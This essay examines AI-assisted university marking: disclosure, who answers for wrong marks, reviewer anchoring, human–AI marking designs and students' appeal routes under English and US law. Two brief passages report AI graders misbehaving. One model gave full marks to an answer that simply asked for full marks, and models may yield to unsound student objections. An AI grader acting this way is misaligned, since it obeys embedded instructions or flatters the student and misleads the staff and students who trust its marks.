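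Labelling AI feedback as human may backfire when people do not believe the label. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave 148 adults recruited online a coding tutorial with feedback written entirely by Claude Sonnet 4, and told 50 of them that the feedback came from a human teaching assistant. Those who did not reject this claim spent 28 per cent longer on the tasks than people who waited just as long for feedback openly labelled as AI. The 23 who did not believe it wrote simpler programs than the openly AI group, and 26 per cent of them said they skimmed the feedback, compared with 7 to 10 per cent in the other groups.

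Both findings are tentative. The difference in time missed the stricter threshold the researchers set in advance, and people who doubted the label may have differed from the others in ways the study did not measure. Still, a lecturer who posts AI comments under their own name takes the same risk, and their students see AI writing every day.

Universities could also try to earn trust by publishing how well a tool performs. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) randomly split 155 students on an American introductory computing course into two groups. All the students knew that AI was grading their short answers, but one group was also told how many past answers the tool had graded and how accurately. That group agreed more that the grading was accurate (0.90 against 0.59 on a scale from −2 to 2), but was no keener to have the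 tool grade their exams (0.78 against 0.84).

The informed students had just read that the grader was about as accurate as people, so some of them may have repeated that claim. The accuracy figures could also mislead, because the researchers aimed for at least 20 test answers per question, and 20 is a small sample. If the grader got 18 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 70 to 97 per cent.

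Concern that a label will put students off sound comments they would otherwise find useful seems a weak reason not to tell them that AI wrote the comments. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the label hardly affected how useful students found the comments. Students did rate labelled comments as less genuine, but this was arguably a fair correction, since nobody had meant the praise. Ratings are also a poor guide to learning. Vu and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Lipnevich and Smith, in which telling students that a computer had written detailed comments on their essays made little difference to their performance. Some distrust is also justified. If a tool marks strong essays too low, a student who receives a 64 from it ought to trust that mark less.

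The Arizona experiments are a better argument for making disclosure compulsory. When disclosure is voluntary, lecturers who say they use AI lose some of their students' trust, while colleagues who use it without saying so keep that trust until somebody finds out. Universities are similarly tempted to say nothing. In the comment article *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026), a quality assurance manager at a London business school, counts students' distrust of AI grading as a risk to a university's reputation.

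### What the student still cannot find out

Suppose the history student is told which model proposed the 64, that the lecturer approved it, what the prompt was, and that the model's average error is five marks. None of these universities requires that much disclosure, and the student still does not know why the essay got 64 instead of 68. The average error does not show whether the model was too harsh on this essay, and the disclosure does not oblige anyone to read the essay and justify the mark.

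LSE staff must tell students when and how they use AI. As with all marking, the school will not accept challenges to academic judgment where staff have used AI-assisted feedback appropriately. A student could still argue that the use was inappropriate, but would need evidence of what the lecturer did, and the guidance contains no instruction for lecturers to keep it.

In *AI in Assessment & Feedback*, the University of Reading asks for transparency that goes "beyond simple disclosure", so that students understand why staff used AI, what it did and did not do, and how human judgment remained central. The role of human judgment is the hardest of these to show, because "reviewed by a human" could mean twenty minutes with the essay or ten seconds with the comments. A notice would be more useful if it named the person who had read the essay and would explain the mark. Orgill and colleagues suggest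 that their students may have accepted AI grading, whether or not they knew how accurate it was, because they could already raise mistakes with the course staff.

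## Who answers for a mark that AI helped to produce

Suppose the history essay marked 64 deserved a first. A model proposed the mark and a lecturer released it, but three experienced historians who read the essay without seeing the mark gave it 74, 75 and 76. Bigger disagreements happen. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, AI and a human marker were 40 marks apart on one bioscience essay in the study by Kay and colleagues.

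A wrong mark is easy to correct once somebody notices it, but it is harder to say who has to explain the mistake and who should stop it from happening to the next student.

### Five parties and one wrong mark

In this invented case, a developer trained a general-purpose model, and a vendor built a marking tool on it, using a prompt that the university cannot see. The university bought the tool and cut the time it allows for marking an essay from 25 minutes to 10. The module leader uploaded the rubric and switched the tool on. The marker read the model's fluent, relevant rationale, skimmed the essay and clicked "approve".

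| Party | What it knew or could have found out | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model and when it changed it, but nothing about this essay | The model, and the warnings that come with it |
| Vendor | Published evidence that models mark strong essays too low | The choice of model, the hidden prompt, and what the marker sees first |
| University | How the tool marks the university's own past essays | Whether to buy the tool, and how much time markers get |
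| Module leader | What a first looks like on this module | The rubric, the sample essays, and whether to use the tool |
| Marker | What the essay said | This mark |

The vendor has the least excuse for not knowing about bunching and bias in AI marks. Studies had found the bunching, and Jadhav and colleagues had advised institutions to consider limiting automated marking to objective subjects until someone develops and tests a way to remove the bias. The vendor also controls settings that a lecturer using a chatbot would choose, such as whether to mark each essay in a separate session, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

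A developer can invalidate other people's checks by changing its model. Williamson cites a warning that companies may do this without notice, so a model tested in September may have changed by the time it marks work in January.

A module leader's rubric does not guarantee accurate AI marking. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Code, an AI agent built for programming, marked handwritten exams with three rubric files to follow. Its totals correlated with the human totals at 0.97 but were still 0.68 marks too high on average. Supplying a model answer can also cause errors. Yeadon and colleagues had five AI models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. With the correct solution in the prompt, all five gave full marks to only 2 worthless answers, down from 13, but they all gave zero to 12 fully correct answers, up from 9. When the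 researchers supplied deliberately wrong solutions, all five models gave no marks to five correct answers to longer questions. A mistake in the module leader's model answer could therefore affect every script.

### A responsibility gap, many hands or a crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict what it will do. No programmer specifies how a machine that learns from data will behave, and its makers and users cannot always foresee it. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame them if the machine causes harm, but that the machine cannot be blamed either.

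The vendor and the university could have predicted that the model would mark many strong essays too low, even though nobody could have predicted that it would give this essay 64. In the same way, a haulage firm that makes its drivers work 16-hour shifts is to blame when one of them crashes, although it cannot predict which one will.

A gap is more plausible when nobody had reason to expect the fault. Suppose the vendor and the university had tested the tool thoroughly, and the developer then changed the model overnight in a way that seemed harmless. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame for the next day's marks, but a lecturer could still reread an essay and correct its mark. Matthias's argument is about who deserves blame, so a university can still give someone the duty to explain and correct marks.

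The problem of many hands fits the case better. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) for decisions to which so many officials contribute that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The history mark would have been right if the vendor had corrected the bias, if the university had tested the tool and rejected it, or if the marker had read the essay properly. Each of them can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented the mistake.

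That excuses none of them, because several people can be fully to blame for the same mistake, as when two electricians both approve a dangerous circuit. Thompson proposed judging individuals by their own contributions. By that standard, a vendor that sold an untested essay marker did worse than a module leader who uploaded a sound rubric. In practice, these contributions are hard to establish, because the student cannot see the vendor's prompt and the university may not have kept the model's proposed mark.

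The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned that the wrong person would be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Elish thought that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and neglected how automation had left them unprepared to take over.

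The history marker could easily become a crumple zone, blamed for a mark they had little control over. Statements about AI marking usually assign responsibility to the person at the end of the process. Sapkota and Murshed, for example, write that the model proposes scores and feedback while "the instructor remains responsible for final grading decisions". But the university allowed the history marker ten minutes for a 2,500-word essay, which is just long enough to read it at 250 words a minute and leaves no time to think about the mark.

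The comparison with the pilots is limited because they had about four minutes, while a marker can stop and read an essay again. If the university had allowed 25 minutes and the marker had still approved the mark of 64 after a glance, it would be fair to blame the marker. Holding markers responsible is reasonable only if they have time to read the work, know what mistakes the tool tends to make, and can reject its marks without justifying themselves every time.

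### Why the university still has to answer

A student should not have to settle any of this before complaining. The university's exam board confirmed the 64, and the student has no dealings with the model's developer. The university therefore has to explain the mark and defend or correct it, whatever went wrong. Likewise, when a partner college teaches and marks for a university's degree, the university remains responsible for the degree's standard.

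The university should answer to the student for the mark, but this can mean little in practice. An organisation can explain a mark only through a person, so the university has to name someone who has read the essay or will read it. It could also accept the complaint in public and then discipline the marker in private, in which case the marker still takes the blame, even if the AI system was at fault. The university also can't investigate a mark without information from the vendor, so its contract needs to give it the proposed marks, the model versions and notice of any changes, and to oblige the vendor to help when a mark is in dispute.

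Williamson considers it essential to state who is accountable for the final mark and exactly what any "human in the loop" is supposed to do, whatever the arrangement. Many universities describe that person's role as reviewing what the AI produces.

### A wrong mark shown to 1,339 teachers

In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou describes the standard reassurance about AI decisions as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, *PNAS Nexus*, June 2026) tested that reassurance on 1,339 Greek schoolteachers.

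Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a suitable subject, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied whether the proposed mark was three points too harsh or three points too lenient, and whether teachers read that it came from a colleague or an AI system. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the right mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the right mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the right one.

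| Proposed mark of 5 | Average distance from the right mark: colleague label | Average distance: AI label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (right mark 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (right mark 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. Without adjustment, the difference was 0.2 points, or about 14 per cent. On a 100-mark scale, the label would lower the student's result by two or three marks. The label had no measurable effect when the mark was too lenient, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

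The teachers also left much of the error in place when they thought a colleague had made it. In the harsh version, nearly half of the three-point error remained, although finding the right mark took only simple arithmetic. No group marked the exercise without seeing a proposed mark, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error came from seeing the 5. Some teachers may also have thought certain answers deserved more credit than others. Still, showing reviewers a wrong mark may do more harm than telling them it came from AI.

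The result for harsh marks is worrying because models tend to mark the best essays too low, and lecturers who behave like these teachers will be especially reluctant to raise those marks.

The evidence for what explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to how able the teachers thought the AI grader was, and some to how responsible they thought it was. But the teachers rated these qualities only after marking. Goulas and colleagues also state that teachers considered human graders more able in every version, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the AI label raised perceived ability in the harsh version.

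The effect may be stronger or weaker among lecturers than among these teachers. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, felt confident with technology or taught humanities, which describes many history lecturers. However, the differences between these groups are uncertain. The teachers also marked a single invented exercise with nothing at stake, and they could see which answers were right, whereas a lecturer marking an essay has no list of right answers. Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity might make people rely more on AI or prompt them to think more independently. A real marking tool would also supply a persuasive rationale.

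### What makes reviewers miss errors

The design of a review task affects how well people do it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When people had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A marking tool that lets a lecturer approve a mark with one click, but requires a written reason for changing it, discourages corrections in the same way.

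People don't always defer to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. A marker could make a similar mistake by treating a model's similar mark as independent confirmation, when the same fluent prose had raised both marks.

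Telling markers that the tool makes mistakes is easy and may help a little. In the experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of people who were warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of people who were not warned. But the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly, and it is easier to notice that a tool makes errors than to find the error in a particular piece of marking.

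### Anchoring and the cost of checking

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number already seen. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, illustrates it with guesses of Elvis Presley's age at death. People who first consider whether he died before or after 45 tend to guess lower than people who first consider 75.

Collins questions whether following AI advice is the same thing. A model's mark may contain useful information about an essay, whereas the number 45 has nothing to do with Elvis. A lecturer who thinks an essay is worth 72, sees the model's 64 and settles on 70 may be acting sensibly if the model is usually right, but the adjustment is a mistake if the model is known to mark strong essays too low. A lecturer who sees the 64 before reading the essay has no mark of their own to compare it with.

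In a paper for Ofqual, Williamson identifies anchoring and uncritical approval as the risks when AI marks first and a person reviews everything, and concludes that this arrangement brings no gain in efficiency. Universities usually adopt AI marking to save time, but reviewing an essay's mark properly is most of the work of marking it. Cutting the time spent on review saves more time but makes the review a weaker check on the mark.

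Checking is also a different skill from marking. Williamson cites Graydon and Lehman's observation that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it themselves, especially when most of it is correct and the process lets them skip the thinking. If fewer people mark, fewer will keep the expertise they need to judge the AI's marks. Williamson also cites legal research that treats AI as the real decision-maker when a person approves its output without scrutiny. Ofqual does not allow AI alone to set a mark in the school qualifications it regulates, but its rules do not cover university degrees. It is a separate legal question whether a quick check would satisfy the EU AI Act's oversight duty or protect the mark from appeal.

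### Four ways to combine a marker and a model

Suppose that marking one of the 120 history essays from scratch takes 25 minutes and reviewing an AI mark properly takes 20. Marking all of them without AI then takes 50 hours. The times below are rough and assume that, in designs where AI flags or refers essays, it does so for a fifth of them.

| Design | Staff time | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
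| AI marks first and a person reviews every essay | 40 hours, or 20 if reviewers get only ten minutes each | Wrong marks that look reasonable to someone who has already seen them |
| A person and AI mark separately, and the university averages their marks | 50 hours | The model's bias, half of which enters the final mark |
| A person marks, and AI flags large differences for a second person | 60 hours | Mistakes that the marker and the model share |
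| AI marks, and a person marks the essays it is least sure about | 10 hours, plus the marking needed to set up and test the system | Mistakes that the model makes confidently |

When AI marks first, a university could cut the cost by having a person review only a sample. But if six of the 120 marks were badly wrong, a random sample of 18 essays would miss all six 37 per cent of the time. Williamson leaves open whether a person would have to mark all the other essays again if the review found a wrong mark that nobody could explain.

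Anchoring cannot affect a lecturer who records a mark before seeing the model's. Averaging the two would still harm the student. If the lecturer gives the history essay 74 and the model gives it 64, the average is 69 and the student loses a first-class mark. The university could instead ask another reader to settle large differences, but that reader would need to be confident about when to side with the lecturer and when with the model.

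**AI as a check on human marks.** Here the lecturer's 74 stands unless a second person finds a reason to change it. Researchers who doubt that AI should set marks often support this use. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the psychology study describes AI as a "second pair of eyes", and the account of the Passau experiment on the science news service idw describes it as a suitable critical second examiner. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compares human and GPT marks for 70 handwritten exams to find inconsistencies that might indicate bias in the instructor's marking.

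Because models bunch their marks, a fixed rule that flagged every eight-mark gap between the model and the lecturer would flag a large share of the firsts, and lecturers might start marking strong essays down to avoid the extra work. The university could instead compare the model's mark with the mark the model usually gives to essays the lecturer has marked at that level. If the model typically gives 64 to essays that people mark at 75, a 52 would be cause for concern but another 64 would not. Williamson recommends monitoring whether the flags affect some groups of students more than others. The second reader should also mark the essay before seeing either mark.

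For essays that affect a degree result, this is the best of the four designs. It takes longer than marking without AI, but a person has read every essay, decided its mark, and can explain that mark to the student.

### Sending uncertain answers to a person

Only the last design could greatly reduce markers' work while directing them to the answers that need human review. CHiLLER, the Stockholm system for short answers, works this way. The model estimates how likely each possible mark is, proposes the most likely one and uses its probability as a measure of confidence. In one demonstration, an answer worth up to three marks gets a proposed mark of 1 with a confidence of 0.34. Because this is below the threshold of 0.50, the system sends the answer to the teacher.

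The threshold is useful only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that marks given with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. CHiLLER's developers therefore adjust the confidence with a number called the temperature, which they choose using answers that a teacher has already marked. The software divides the logarithm of each probability by the temperature and converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. If only two marks are possible, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33, so the system proposes the same mark with less confidence.

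Raikote and colleagues tested the system on 180 answers from a 2025 exam. In 12 cases, its mark differed from the teacher's by two or more.

| Threshold | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 of 12 |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 of 12 |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 of 12 |

At 0.50, the teacher marks 16 per cent of the answers and catches three-quarters of the large errors. Three students would receive an unchecked mark that was wrong by at least two points on that answer, and 24 more would receive one that was wrong by one point.

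The 16 per cent figure also leaves out most of the teacher's work. The exam had 976 answers. The developers used 657 of them, with the teacher's marks, to adapt the model to the exam and another 139 to calibrate its confidence. Including the 29 that the model referred back, the teacher marked 825 answers, or 85 per cent. On a larger exam the teacher might need to mark a smaller share, but the test does not show how small. The developers could not reuse an earlier calibration, because one based on previous years' exams made the system overconfident on the new one.

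The system can assign high confidence to a mark even when a student has cheated. One version, which the developers had not adapted enough, gave full marks with maximum confidence to an answer that only asked for full marks. When the system refers an answer to the teacher, it shows its proposed mark, which may sway the teacher's own judgement. The system is least reliable on these answers, and its mark was right for only 34.5 per cent of them. Developers could easily improve this by hiding the mark until the teacher has entered one.

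A lecturer using a commercial chatbot might ask it how confident it is in each mark. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that these self-reported scores were better calibrated than the alternatives it tested, but that they clustered near the top of the scale. If a model's reported confidence is at least 0.9 for almost every answer, a threshold of 0.8 will refer very few to a human marker, so the lecturer has to set the threshold using answers people have already marked.

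Disagreement between models can also help identify which answers to send to a person. For the school and textbook physics questions, Yeadon and colleagues found that the more widely the five models' marks were spread, the larger the error in their average tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The fifth of answers with the widest spread accounted for 59 per cent of the total error. Sending those to a person would leave an average error of 6.5 per cent of the available marks in the rest, compared with 12.7 per cent across all answers.

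The correlation was only 0.40 for university exam questions. For essays it was −0.28, so choosing the essays on which the models disagreed most would have caught less of the error than choosing at random. The human marks for those essays were themselves unreliable, which makes the models' errors hard to measure. But the three models in the psychology study also tended to make the same mistakes, which is another reason to doubt that disagreement identifies errors. If several models had all given the history essay a mark in the low 60s, it would not have been sent to the one person who could have recognised it as a first.

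## How a student can challenge an AI mark

If the university's checks all miss a wrong mark, the student who received it may be the only person left with a reason to question it. A history student who expected a first and got 64, for example, needs five things to challenge the mark effectively.

The student needs to know that a model proposed the mark, and needs reasons specific enough to dispute. A student can check the comment "omits taxation" against the essay, but "could be more critical" is very hard to contest. The university's rules must recognise the objection as a ground for challenge. Someone who did not make the original decision, and who knows enough history to judge the essay, must review the challenge. If it succeeds, the university must change the mark and, if the same fault could have affected the other 119 essays, check those too.

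Students often lack some of these even when people do all the marking. In a Wonkhe article, *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA's drive for simplicity*, Jim Dickinson (2026) cites Public First research on what stops students from complaining. For 36 per cent, the biggest barrier was doubt that complaining would make a difference, and a quarter feared consequences for their grades or relationships with staff. Only 8 per cent had heard of the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints in England and Wales after their universities have dealt with them.

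### A wrong penalty and a wrong mark

A student can win an appeal against a late penalty with documents alone. Suppose a history essay marked at 64 lost ten marks for being two days late. The student may have had an extension that nobody entered in the system, or the software may still use a deduction that the university has since reduced. The software may also have counted a bank holiday that the regulations exclude, in which case the student should have lost only five marks and received 59. An administrator with no knowledge of history can settle any of these points and work out the correct mark.

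Similar mistakes can affect an AI mark:

| Mistake | Late penalty | AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | An extension is missing from the record | The tool received only half the essay |
| Wrong rule | The software uses an old deduction | The prompt contains another module's rubric |
| Wrong application | The software counts a bank holiday | The model treats a strong argument as a weak one |

Documents, if they were kept, can show that the model received only half of the essay or used the wrong rubric. They cannot show what the mark should have been, because someone has to read the essay to judge that. If the model had the whole essay and the right rubric but gave the argument too little credit, the student has no document to cite and can only argue that the essay deserves a higher mark.

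Universities generally refuse to hear challenges to academic judgment. The University of Oxford (2026) notes in its guidance on appeals that students often don't realise they are making one. It counts any dispute about the quality of the work or the criteria staff applied as a challenge to academic judgment, but not a dispute about the administration of marking. A student who finds that the lecturer uploaded the wrong rubric should therefore complain about the upload, not about how well the essay met the criteria.

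### The bar on reviewing academic judgment in England

A student cannot avoid this restriction by going to the OIA. Section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 excludes from the OIA's remit any part of a complaint that concerns "matters of academic judgment".

The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* defines academic judgment as a judgment on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", so a decision does not count just because an academic made it. Academic judgment normally covers marks, degree classes, and whether feedback is correct or adequate. The OIA can consider whether a procedure was fair, whether the university followed it, what the facts were, how the university weighed the evidence, and whether there was bias.

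Anyone can see that two pages of the student's essay discuss taxation. But the university can reply that the comment meant the essay did not discuss taxation adequately, which takes a historian to judge.

The courts follow a similar principle. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire & Humberside* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that judges will not decide issues of academic judgment, and the standard example is what mark a student deserves. Perlen's Lancaster University thesis, *A Doctrinal Analysis of the Academic Judgment Immunity within Higher Education*, found no single legal definition of academic judgment or test for it. The University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* page defines it by the knowledge and expertise that staff and external examiners use to reach a decision. That wording fits a model's mark less easily than the OIA's does, because it describes how people decide as well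 as what they decide.

A student cannot ask the OIA to compare an essay with its mark. There is a good reason for this, since complaints staff are not historians and would probably mark a history essay worse than the department did. But it also means the OIA cannot make that comparison even when the marking was careless.

The OIA is rewriting its scheme but cannot remove Parliament's bar on complaints about academic judgment. Its draft describes academic judgment as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make. Dickinson considers this clearer than the current rules but finds that the draft gives less detail on what the OIA can review. The draft would also halve the time limit for complaints to six months. Students would lose the right to have a different reviewer reconsider a finding that their complaint is outside the OIA's remit. A student challenging an AI mark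 might well need that right, because the OIA could treat a complaint that nobody exercised academic judgment as a dispute about academic judgment.

The consultation closed on 31 July 2026. OIA's *Scheme Consultation* (2026) page says final proposals will go to the OIA Board later in the year, and IHE's *Response to OIA Scheme consultation* (2026) gives autumn 2027 as the intended start date for a revised scheme.

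### Two complaints that the OIA rejected

OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a summary of case CS072506, concerns an MBA student who found the feedback on a dissertation too generic to be useful. An AI detection tool had flagged part of the feedback as AI-generated. The student wanted the university to reconsider the work and provide more detailed feedback. The university denied that anyone had used AI and said its markers followed a standard marking scheme and a set template. It also said the writing in the flagged passages was not noticeably different from the rest.

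The OIA did not uphold the complaint. It thought the university had reasonably given more weight to the marker's account than to an unreliable detection tool, and it treated the quality of the feedback as a matter of academic judgment. It also noted that the university had double-marked the dissertation and that an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

The decision helps later students somewhat, because the OIA treated the use of AI as a factual question and considered evidence about it. But the detection tool's result was weak evidence, and students rarely have anything better. The records that would show whether a marker used AI, such as the prompt and the model's proposed mark, belong to the university, if they exist. The OIA also did not need to decide what would follow if a model had set the mark, because it accepted the university's position that the marker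 had not used AI.

The OIA's *Free speech* (2026), a summary of case CS082602, describes a more useful response. A student who had failed the final attempt at a core module claimed that the markers had departed from the published criteria and marked the work down for its political views. The university asked another academic with relevant expertise to review the work, who found the mark reasonable. The OIA found that the university had already marked and moderated the work properly, but called the extra review good practice. The OIA still let the university dismiss the complaint as a challenge to academic judgment.

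A student with an AI mark would benefit greatly from a review like that one. The review would be a better check if the reviewer marked the essay before seeing the original mark, which could otherwise pull the reviewer's mark towards it.

### The American test

American courts also defer to academics, but in *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985) the US Supreme Court set out a test for when courts should stop deferring. The university had dismissed Scott Ewing from a six-year programme leading to an undergraduate degree and a medical degree after he scored 235 on a national medical exam with a pass mark of 345. His score was the lowest in the programme's history. Ewing argued that his dismissal was arbitrary because every other student at the medical school who had failed the exam had been allowed to retake it.

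The court ruled for the university. It held that judges may override a genuinely academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted academic norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". Nine members of a review board had considered Ewing's record and voted unanimously to drop him, then voted the same way after hearing him in person.

A student whose lecturer released a model's mark without reading the essay could argue that nobody exercised professional judgment. The student would find it hard to win on the mark alone, because competent markers often disagree by several marks, and a 64 for an essay that deserves 70 is not a drastic departure from academic norms. A log showing that the lecturer never opened the essay would be much better evidence, but *Ewing* did not involve such evidence, so it is unclear how a court would treat it.

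The case was also a constitutional challenge to dismissal from a US public university, and the court assumed, without deciding, that Ewing had a constitutional right at stake. The test may be weaker in practice than it sounds. *Judicial Deference to Academic Decisions* describes courts often ruling for universities, seemingly without looking closely at the evidence that anyone exercised genuine professional judgment.

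### Could AI marking remove the protection?

In *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, October 2026), Dickinson argues that English universities may lose the legal protection for academic judgment. The law protects that judgment because it is an expert's view, so an expert must have assessed the work. The OIA can investigate who or what decided a mark, because that is a question of fact. If an academic approved a model's proposed mark without judging the work independently, nobody formed the view that the law protects.

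**Does the protection depend on an expert having formed a view?** The wording of the law is a difficulty for Dickinson. Section 12 excludes *matters* of academic judgment, and the mark a history essay deserves is such a matter whether a historian, a model or chance produced the 64. A student's complaint would still fail if it asked the OIA to find that the essay was worth 74. But the student could ask for a finding that no qualified person had marked the essay, and the OIA could decide that without any knowledge of the essay's subject.

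Some case law supports this distinction. In the High Court case *Mustafa v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education* (2013), a master's student challenged a finding that he had plagiarised parts of an essay on the Dubai metro. Mr Justice Males held that the bar covers only decisions that involve "an exercise of judgment". If software showed that a student had copied a whole article from the internet without acknowledgement, a finding of plagiarism would require no judgment. He also noted that courts have been willing to ask whether academics made a judgment in good faith, and suggested that the same condition might be implicit in section 12.

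Finding that a student has copied an entire article takes no academic judgment, but marking a history essay does, even if nobody exercised any. The court in Mustafa's case did not consider what happens when a decision needs judgment and nobody exercises it. Mustafa also lost. He had put numbered references after passages copied word for word, and the judge held that deciding whether this was "proper acknowledgement" took academic judgment. The judge rejected the argument that the university had merely applied rules to facts, so a student is unlikely to succeed by arguing that a model only applied the rubric.

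*Mustafa* quotes a 2012 ruling, *Cardao-Pito*, that may be more useful to students. The judge in that case held that the OIA could consider a complaint about a supervisor's conduct even though the conduct had affected the student's work and mark. By analogy, the OIA could consider a complaint that a university used a marking tool carelessly, as long as the student did not ask it to re-mark the essay.

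The most secure part of the argument is that who decided the mark is a question of fact. The OIA's guidance puts the facts of a complaint outside academic judgment, and in the MBA case the OIA considered evidence about how the marker had worked. Dickinson points out that the marker's account, which decided that case, will be different once AI is officially part of marking. A marker could no longer answer the complaint by denying any use of AI, and would have to explain what they did themselves.

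**Does approving an AI mark count as forming a view?** A lecturer who reads the whole essay, considers the proposed mark of 64 and agrees with it has formed a view, even if the 64 influenced it, but one who clicks "approve" without opening the essay has not. Dickinson argues that AI saves time only when the academic doesn't redo the thinking, at which point the judgment is no longer theirs. This goes too far, because a lecturer might decide the mark alone and save time by having a model draft the comments.

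Most disputes would fall between these cases, such as when a lecturer skims the essay for ten minutes before approving the AI's mark. Human marking can be just as rushed. In an earlier Wonkhe article, Dickinson recalled academics complaining about workload models that allowed 15 minutes to read, mark and comment on a 2,000-word essay. If a rushed approval does not count as academic judgment, some rushed human marks may not either. The OIA and the courts might hesitate to adopt a principle that cast doubt on so many ordinary marks.

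A university could defend an AI mark by saying that one expert wrote the rubric and another approved the marks. This defence works for a multiple-choice quiz. For a history essay, it works only if the person who approved the mark read the essay, because the rubric leaves open whether that essay deserves a first. Approval by an exam board does not meet this condition, since exam boards do not read essays.

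A stronger argument for the university is that choosing the tool was itself an academic judgment. Its historians might, for example, have tested the tool on several hundred past essays, concluded that it marked well enough, and said so in the regulations. Deciding whether a marking method is good enough takes expertise. A student could still object that no expert had judged their own essay, but it is less clear that the law requires an expert to do so.

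Neither *Mustafa* nor the MBA case settles whether a mark that nobody judged would lose its protection. Even if it did, the university could probably put things right by having a historian mark the essay properly, and the historian might also give it 64. That would take about 25 minutes for one essay. But if nobody had read 90 of the 120 essays, 90 students could make the same complaint, and marking all 90 would take 37.5 hours.

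Some students will not need Dickinson's argument, because their university has promised that a person will mark their work. Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers* reports that some universities consider AI-assisted marking a breach of their regulations, and that the University of Leicester refers to assessment by "trained, human experts". If a lecturer there let a model set the mark, the student could complain that the university had broken its own rules, and the OIA can review such a complaint.

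### An experiment in which language models reviewed the appeals

A university might also use AI to review appeals. Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025), in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, describe doing this at Gebze Technical University in Turkey. Their tool, AI-PAT, marked about 850 quiz and exam papers from a second-year programming course with 102 students. The students wrote their answers by hand, then typed them into a form. Language models marked the typed versions against a rubric that a model had helped to write.

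A student who disagreed with a mark could submit an objection. A language model then received the question, the rubric, the answer, the original evaluation and the objection, and wrote a reply. The researchers do not mention a lecturer having to approve changes.

Of 185 appeals, 137 (74 per cent) led to a different mark. The average for all the appealed work rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100. Since 48 of the marks stayed the same, the others rose by an average of

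(34.4 − 21.6) × 185 ÷ 137 = 17 marks.

Students chose which marks to appeal and tended to choose low ones, so the 74 per cent is not the tool's error rate. If each appeal concerned a different paper, the tool changed the marks of about 16 per cent of all papers. That isn't the error rate either, because students have little reason to appeal against marks that are too high, and some with marks that are too low will not bother.

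A changed mark also doesn't show that the original was wrong. The model's prompt contained an argument for a higher mark and none for keeping the old one, and language models sometimes give way to a confident objection even when it is unsound. Nobody independently re-marked the appealed answers. Even a human re-mark would have left some doubt, because human markers can disagree. When two people marked the same exam question on 30 papers, one gave an average of 6.8 out of 15 and the other 9.0.

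A better experiment would send each appealed answer back to the model twice more, once with no objection and once with a clearly wrong objection. If marks rose just as much after the wrong objections, students would be gaining marks for persistence. To estimate the error rate, several people would have to mark a random sample of all 850 papers without seeing the model's marks.

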